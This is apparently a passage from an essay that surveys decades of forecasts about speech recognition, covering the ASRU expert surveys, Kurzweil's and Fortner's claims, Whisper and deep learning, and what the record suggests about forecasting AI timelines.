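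Huang's forecast came true about three years early on one well-known test, when compared with ordinary professional transcription, but not for speech in general. An interviewer for the computing society ACM attributed to him the estimate that voice recognition had improved by 20% a year for twenty years. If that means errors, a WER of 43% in 1996 would have fallen to 0.5% by 2016. The actual fall on Switchboard, to 5.8%, was roughly 10% a year, although the recordings were not identical. Between 2011 and 2016, the error rate of the best deep networks on the same calls fell from 16.1% to 5.8%, or between 18 and 19% a year. Huang's rate therefore fits the five years after deep learning arrived much better than the fifteen before it.

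### One network from sound to text

Microsoft's 2016 system still used separate acoustic and language models. It combined several networks that scored sounds, listed the 500 most likely transcripts, and used other networks to choose among them. Other researchers were already training single networks to turn sound directly into text, without a separate pronunciation dictionary or HMM.

One of these, Deep Speech 2, came from the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. It had a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a standard test of clearly read English, compared with 5.8% for people. Its developers suspected that there was "little room for a generic speech system to further improve" on such speech. This forecast, unlike the optimistic ones of earlier decades, was too pessimistic. By 2021 the best error rate had fallen by another 73%, to 1.4%.

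Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that systems trained on LibriSpeech matched or beat a person on its recordings but made about twice as many errors as a person on others. They suspect that the test measured different abilities in machines and people, because the systems had been trained on hundreds of hours of very similar speech and the human listener had not. The same objection applies to Microsoft's parity result, since its system had been trained on a great many telephone conversations.

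Radford and colleagues at OpenAI responded by training a system called Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web, compared with about 1,000 hours in a typical academic dataset. Whisper takes in up to 30 seconds of sound and predicts the transcript piece by piece, using the text so far as context. Many of the web transcripts were poor, and the developers wrote filters to remove the worst. Early versions still made up names for the speakers, because many web transcripts include speakers' names.

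OpenAI then tested Whisper on standard datasets without training it on any of them, and found that it approached human accuracy and robustness. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, concludes that the scale and variety of data can make up for a lack of carefully prepared transcripts.

Modern systems have little left to gain on clearly read English. Codesota, a site that collects test results, reports error rates of 1.5 to 2% on LibriSpeech in *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), close to the rate of mistakes in the reference transcripts. Researchers have moved to tests with noise, several speakers and many languages. Aksënova and Flynn had warned in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that systems with impressive scores still struggled when put to a different use. Researchers have found higher error rates for children, for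 elderly people, and for Black speakers compared with white speakers in the United States.

The amount of speech available for training varies greatly between languages. Whisper's training data included about 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts, but only 117,000 hours for 96 other languages combined, an average of about 1,200 hours each. Names are also difficult because sound alone may not identify them. Hannun cites an experiment in which giving a speech recognition system the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised from 2.4% to 73.5%.

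### Speech and the keyboard

Accurate recognition did not replace typing. Laptops still come with keyboards, phones display them on the screen, and typing is still the usual way to write. But speech recognition has also become common. Hannun wrote in 2021 that most people had rarely used it before 2010, but many now used it daily to search, send text messages and talk to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Most of this use is on phones and household devices rather than at desks, much as Acero of Microsoft had expected in 2005.

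Errors explain part of the keyboard's survival, because people speak faster than they type but then have to make corrections. Suppose someone speaks at *s* words a minute, types at *t*, and needs *c* seconds to find and fix each error. Dictation saves time only if the WER is below

(60/*t* − 60/*s*) / *c*

Two journalists' experiences give a rough idea of *c*. In Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016), one timed himself typing up an interview with Huang and needed 2.6 minutes for each minute of talk. The other, writing in Scientific American, found that correcting a transcript with 94% accuracy could take almost as long as typing it by hand. At 150 spoken words a minute, such a transcript has nine errors a minute, so each would take up to 17 seconds to correct. People who dictate their own words need less time because they remember what they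 said, so ten seconds is a reasonable guess for them.

With that figure, someone who types 40 words a minute gains from dictation once the WER is below 11%, while someone who types 80 needs it below 3.5%. The program that the New Zealand Herald tried in 2001 had a WER of 40% or more, which would have slowed both of them down. Microsoft's 5.8% in 2016 would have helped only the slower typist. Current systems reach 2% on clear speech, which is low enough to help both.

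By this reckoning, recognition is now accurate enough to save even a fairly fast typist some time, at least in a quiet room, so accuracy can no longer be the main obstacle there. But the formula leaves out the thinking and rearranging that take up much of the time spent writing, which faster input does not shorten. It also leaves out tasks that are often easier by hand, such as moving a clause or changing a figure in a spreadsheet. Dictating in a shared office also disturbs colleagues and lets them hear the contents. Hannun expected most recognition to move onto people's own devices, which would keep recordings off company servers and reduce delays, but colleagues would still be disturbed and able to overhear.

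Speech recognition has replaced typing most clearly in transcription. By 2022 machine-made transcripts were so common on the web that Whisper's developers had to write software to keep them out of the training data, partly by looking for text entirely in capitals or without commas. Hannun's nine predictions for 2030 do not include the disappearance of the keyboard, but he did predict that machines would do 99% of transcription by then, with people checking the results and handling the difficult passages.

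## What does the record show about forecasting AI?

Most of the forecasts so far come from people who chose to speak in public, often with a product or laboratory to promote. A series of surveys gives a better idea of what specialists believed. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, respondents at ASRU, a workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding, were given a list of statements. They named the year in which each had come true or would come true, or answered "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines the results of all five surveys.

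The first answers were so negative that the attendees considered how funding agencies might react and decided not to publish them. The results came out in 2005, so for eight years outsiders heard the promises without knowing about these doubts. The table covers the twelve statements that appeared in every survey. The horizon is the number of years from the survey to the median date.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Horizon in years | Answers of "never" |
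|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

In the joke, the predicted date of success moves back one year every year. The specialists' median date moved back eighteen years between 1997 and 2009, faster than in the joke, but only two years over the next twelve. The overall median was never five years away, although in both 1997 and 2003 the median respondent expected most automated telephone systems to accept speech in exactly five years.

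These samples were small and self-selected, especially the last, and respondents favored round numbers. One of the twelve statements is also a joke, that people will miss work because they are hoarse from talking and will buy keyboards as an alternative. In 1997, 68% said this would never happen. The overall median therefore measures respondents' mood, and the answers to individual statements are more informative.

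| Statement | Median in 1997 | Median in 2009 | Median in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Most automated telephone systems accept speech | 2002 | 2015 | 2021 |
| Voice recognition is common in the home | 2007 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Machines match the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2035 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2030 |

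The nearest dates moved 15 to 20 years later, while the most distant moved 20 years earlier. This fits the common saying, repeated by Hannun, that short-term forecasts of technology are too optimistic and long-term ones too pessimistic. He argues that people assume progress is linear when it is exponential, so they expect too much at first and too little later. But the dates in the last column are mostly opinions too, and people who answered "about 2025" to every question would produce much the same pattern.

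Specialists became more pessimistic about human-level transcription just before the breakthrough. Their median forecast moved from 2020 in 1997 to 2035 in 2009, two years before Microsoft's first results with deep networks on telephone calls. Microsoft reported parity with human transcribers in 2016, though only on such calls. Measured against that result, the 1997 median was four years too late and the 2009 median nineteen years too late. The 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

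Many also failed to foresee the replacement of their own methods, despite knowing them well. In 2003, nearly all recognisers used hidden Markov models, and 41% of respondents said that most would never completely abandon them. By 2021 nobody said so, and the median predicted date for abandoning them was 2025.

However, the specialists' forecasts about replacing the keyboard were much better than those of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had founded one of the first dictation companies. Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that by 2009 people would create most text with dictation software far more accurate than human transcribers, though they would still use keyboards. The median ASRU respondent in 2003 expected most text to be created by dictation by 2100, and the median respondent in 2009 answered "never".

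Kurzweil graded the forecast "Partially correct" in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He pointed to a dictation app that had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, but conceded that it did not produce most text. Only the forecast's claim that people would still use keyboards had clearly come true.

### Fortner's obituary for speech recognition

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner (2010) made the opposite mistake in *Rest in Peas*. He claimed that accuracy had "flat-lined" in 2001 at about 80%, or about 200 errors per thousand words, that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that researchers had given up on matching human accuracy. That December the columnist David Pogue, in *Talk to the Machine*, reported 99.9% accuracy, or one error per thousand words, from dictation software that he had not trained to his voice.

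Both figures are believable because they describe different tasks. Fortner's came from tests on conversation, in which people talk to each other without planning their sentences or thinking about the machine. Pogue was dictating into a microphone, and he warned that the software handled background noise poorly and worked better for speakers without an accent. He told readers who asked that it could not transcribe their phone calls and interviews.

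Dictation had improved during the years Fortner described as flat. Coding Horror, which spread the 80% figure to many programmers, also told the story of Mike Bliss, who read a poem to his PC in 2004. The software transcribed the line "like a baby, it listens" as "like a baby, it nuisance". In 2008, after five minutes of voice training, the software got all but two words of the poem right.

Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means nothing without context. Recognisers tuned for narrow tasks reached accuracy in the high 90s. He agreed that the US Defense Department's research agency had cut some funding for spoken dialogue systems, but said the agency had started a large project to interpret speech and text in many languages. A commenter at Coding Horror said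 the last result on Fortner's graph was more than eight years old. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* objected that Fortner had barely mentioned mobile phones, where speech recognition was spreading fastest.

Fortner was right that machines transcribed conversation badly. His claim that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end" also holds up fairly well, since researchers soon replaced a central part of it. But he wrongly inferred that no other approach was close. Pieraccini had guessed that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better recipe, and the deep networks that arrived the next year drew heavily on work at the University of Toronto.

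### Are AI forecasts habitually too early?

The usual lesson from speech recognition is that AI researchers promise too much too soon. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for this pattern in 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, of when machines would match human intelligence. Of these, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar cluster. Forecasters who name a date twenty years away can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire.

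Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert, so Kurzweil ended up in both groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong reanalysed the data by profession. Of the researchers working on human-level AI, 54% predicted a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

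The cluster remains after the correction, but it does not prove that forecasts are usually too early. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early. A prediction of 2050 might turn out to be thirty years too late, but nobody could have known that in 2012. Speech recognition is more useful here because some of its predicted dates can be checked for being either too early or too late, and there are errors of both kinds.

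Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from progress that needs a new insight. The speech record fits this distinction. The Bakers of Dragon Systems forecast well in 1993 because they already had a method and needed only faster computers. To do as well, the ASRU respondents of 2009 would have needed to foresee a change of method.

### Demonstrations and the last errors

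Successful demonstrations encouraged many of the early predicted dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the underlying error the "first-step fallacy": the belief that any improvement in a program is progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he compared this to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as a step towards landing on the moon.

In an excerpt from his book, Kurzweil (1999) says he could dictate the rest of it to his company's latest product at about a hundred words a minute, though he wrote fewer because he kept changing his mind. He was an expert user with strong reasons to persevere, so he was a poor guide to what most writers would do.

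The Bakers' 1980s machine, which recognized words spoken separately, did lead to a product for continuous speech, but it took fourteen years. Their demonstration was good evidence that dictation was possible, but it gave little indication of when people would want to buy it.

Much of the delay comes from removing the remaining errors. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, described this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a "march of nines". He said that each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work.

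During the deep learning period, the best speech recognition error rates fell by roughly 20% a year, both on Switchboard between 2011 and 2016 and on LibriSpeech between 2015 and 2021. At that pace, cutting errors tenfold takes about ten years. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy removes 90 errors per thousand words, but the next tenfold cut removes only nine, so steady progress can look like a slowdown.

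The rate of improvement hardly changed in these figures, which counts against the stronger claim that the last errors are the hardest. But laboratories were working on fixed tests. The speech researcher Michael Picheny, whose 2018 lecture appears in Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda*, argued that there was still "a long way to go" with noise, accents and unfamiliar subjects. Hannun noted in 2021 that machines had beaten people on the best-known tests, but that people still understood speech better in most settings.

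### Computing power, timing and use

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a different lesson in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, and gave speech recognition as an example. Adam Coates, who led speech work at Baidu, told Y Combinator (2017) that his team had started from a similar hypothesis. They suspected that a lack of scale had been holding speech recognition back, so they applied ideas already in the research literature to far more data.

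Harpy, the system that met the targets of the American research contest of the 1970s, relied on a hand-written grammar, so Sutton's description of the contest as a victory for statistical methods is too simple. His lesson fits the later decades better, but even then more data was not enough on its own, since Microsoft's 2011 network matched an older system trained on far more speech. Someone who accepted the lesson in full in 1990 still could not have used it to predict when speech recognition would succeed, because they would have had to guess how much data and computing was enough and which method could use them.

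Some people defend the early forecasters by saying that they were wrong only about the timing. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, calculates that speech recognition took 62 years to become good enough for casual use, not the five Licklider predicted, counting to OpenAI's Whisper system in 2022. Counting to Dragon's 1997 product gives 37 years. Either way, the forecasters were right that machines would one day take dictation, which others had thought impossible.

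The date is often the useful part of a forecast. Kurzweil writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he began studying trends to time his own projects. A company that had relied on the 1965 date would have gone bankrupt long before it had a product to sell.

Even a correct forecast of when a technology will work can mislead about whether people will use it. Moore's timeline of speech technology includes two findings from 2016. In June, a survey found only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in public. In August, a Stanford study found speech recognition had beaten people at typing. Coding Horror had already asked in 2010 whether anyone would want even perfect voice control. Pogue thought most users of speech software wished they did not have to use it.

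This lesson also has limits, since people did take up speech recognition on phones and household devices once it was accurate enough. A forecaster could guess where it would matter first by considering what people would otherwise use, as Acero of Microsoft did in 2005. The ASRU respondents of 2021 still did not expect most text to be dictated until 2050.

### One technology, chosen for its failures

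People tell the story of speech recognition because its forecasts failed, so it is a poor basis for a general rule. It shows that well-informed people can be decades too early in predicting a technology that eventually works, but not how often this happens, just as a list of famous bankruptcies doesn't show how often companies fail.

Kurzweil also accuses his critics of "selection bias", for discussing his few failures and ignoring the rest. Of his 147 predictions for 2009, he counts 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. Scoring a complete list is the right method, because nobody can leave out the awkward cases. But Kurzweil scored his own predictions, and his treatment of the dictation forecast shows that he did so generously. His "essentially correct" category includes predictions that he thought would come true a few years late.

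The ASRU surveys are better in this respect, because their organisers fixed the statements in advance and, apart from the delay after 1997, published the answers whether or not they made the field look good. But they cover only one technology. A general rule about AI forecasts would need similar lists from many fields, including those whose forecasts have not become a joke, with someone other than the forecasters scoring them.

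### How people use the example in debates about AI timelines

Sceptics have used speech recognition to argue against forecasts of human-level AI since at least 2010. In May of that year, a writer at Econlib (2010) quoted Fortner's claim that accuracy had stopped improving, and concluded that "Raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems". The writer meant this to count against Kurzweil's larger predictions, but the evidence soon went out of date. A course page, *Overly Optimistic AI Claims*, still presents Kurzweil's dictation forecast as a warning, though it attributes the forecast to the wrong book.

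*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) places such episodes in a longer history of optimism and heavy investment alternating with disappointment. A former Bell Labs speech researcher had already supported Mitchell's scepticism in a 2018 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Melanie Miller says, "As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades"*. He thought speech recognition had made "tremendous strides" but was still so far below human performance that the difference was one of kind. Whisper, which came much closer to human accuracy, appeared in 2022.

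People who expect rapid progress tell the later part of the story. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, joined Baidu's speech group in late 2014. In the podcaster Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei traces his belief in scaling, the idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting better, to that work. At the time, people were always saying that the field lacked the algorithms it needed. In December 2014, *Speech recognition is about to get frighteningly good* (Clark, 2014) predicted that voice-operated shopping assistants and devices that coped with noise were on the way. That forecast did well, but Clark made it after deep learning had begun to work, when the remaining progress looked more like a matter of long, steady effort.

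In his 2023 essay, Karpathy treated Licklider's forecast as practice for judging present ones, and suggested that "20 years away" is a codeword for "no idea, long time". He thought speech was still not on course to become the main way of using computers. Two years later he told Patel that human-level AI was about a decade away, a more cautious forecast than some heads of AI companies were giving.

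The joke has also spread to other technologies. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects technology executives of repeatedly saying that each AI breakthrough is the same number of years away, and cites Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars from 2015 to 2025. Forecasts of human-level AI have been less regular. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, they shortened sharply when new reasoning models appeared, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than at the start.

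Surveys of AI researchers resemble the ASRU results more closely. Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecast a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, about 24 years after the survey. For the closely related "full automation of labour", the same researchers put the 50% date at 2116, so their answers depended heavily on the wording. In 2009, speech specialists had predicted a similar wait for human-level transcription, and they could not have known that a change of method would soon make that prediction look much too long.
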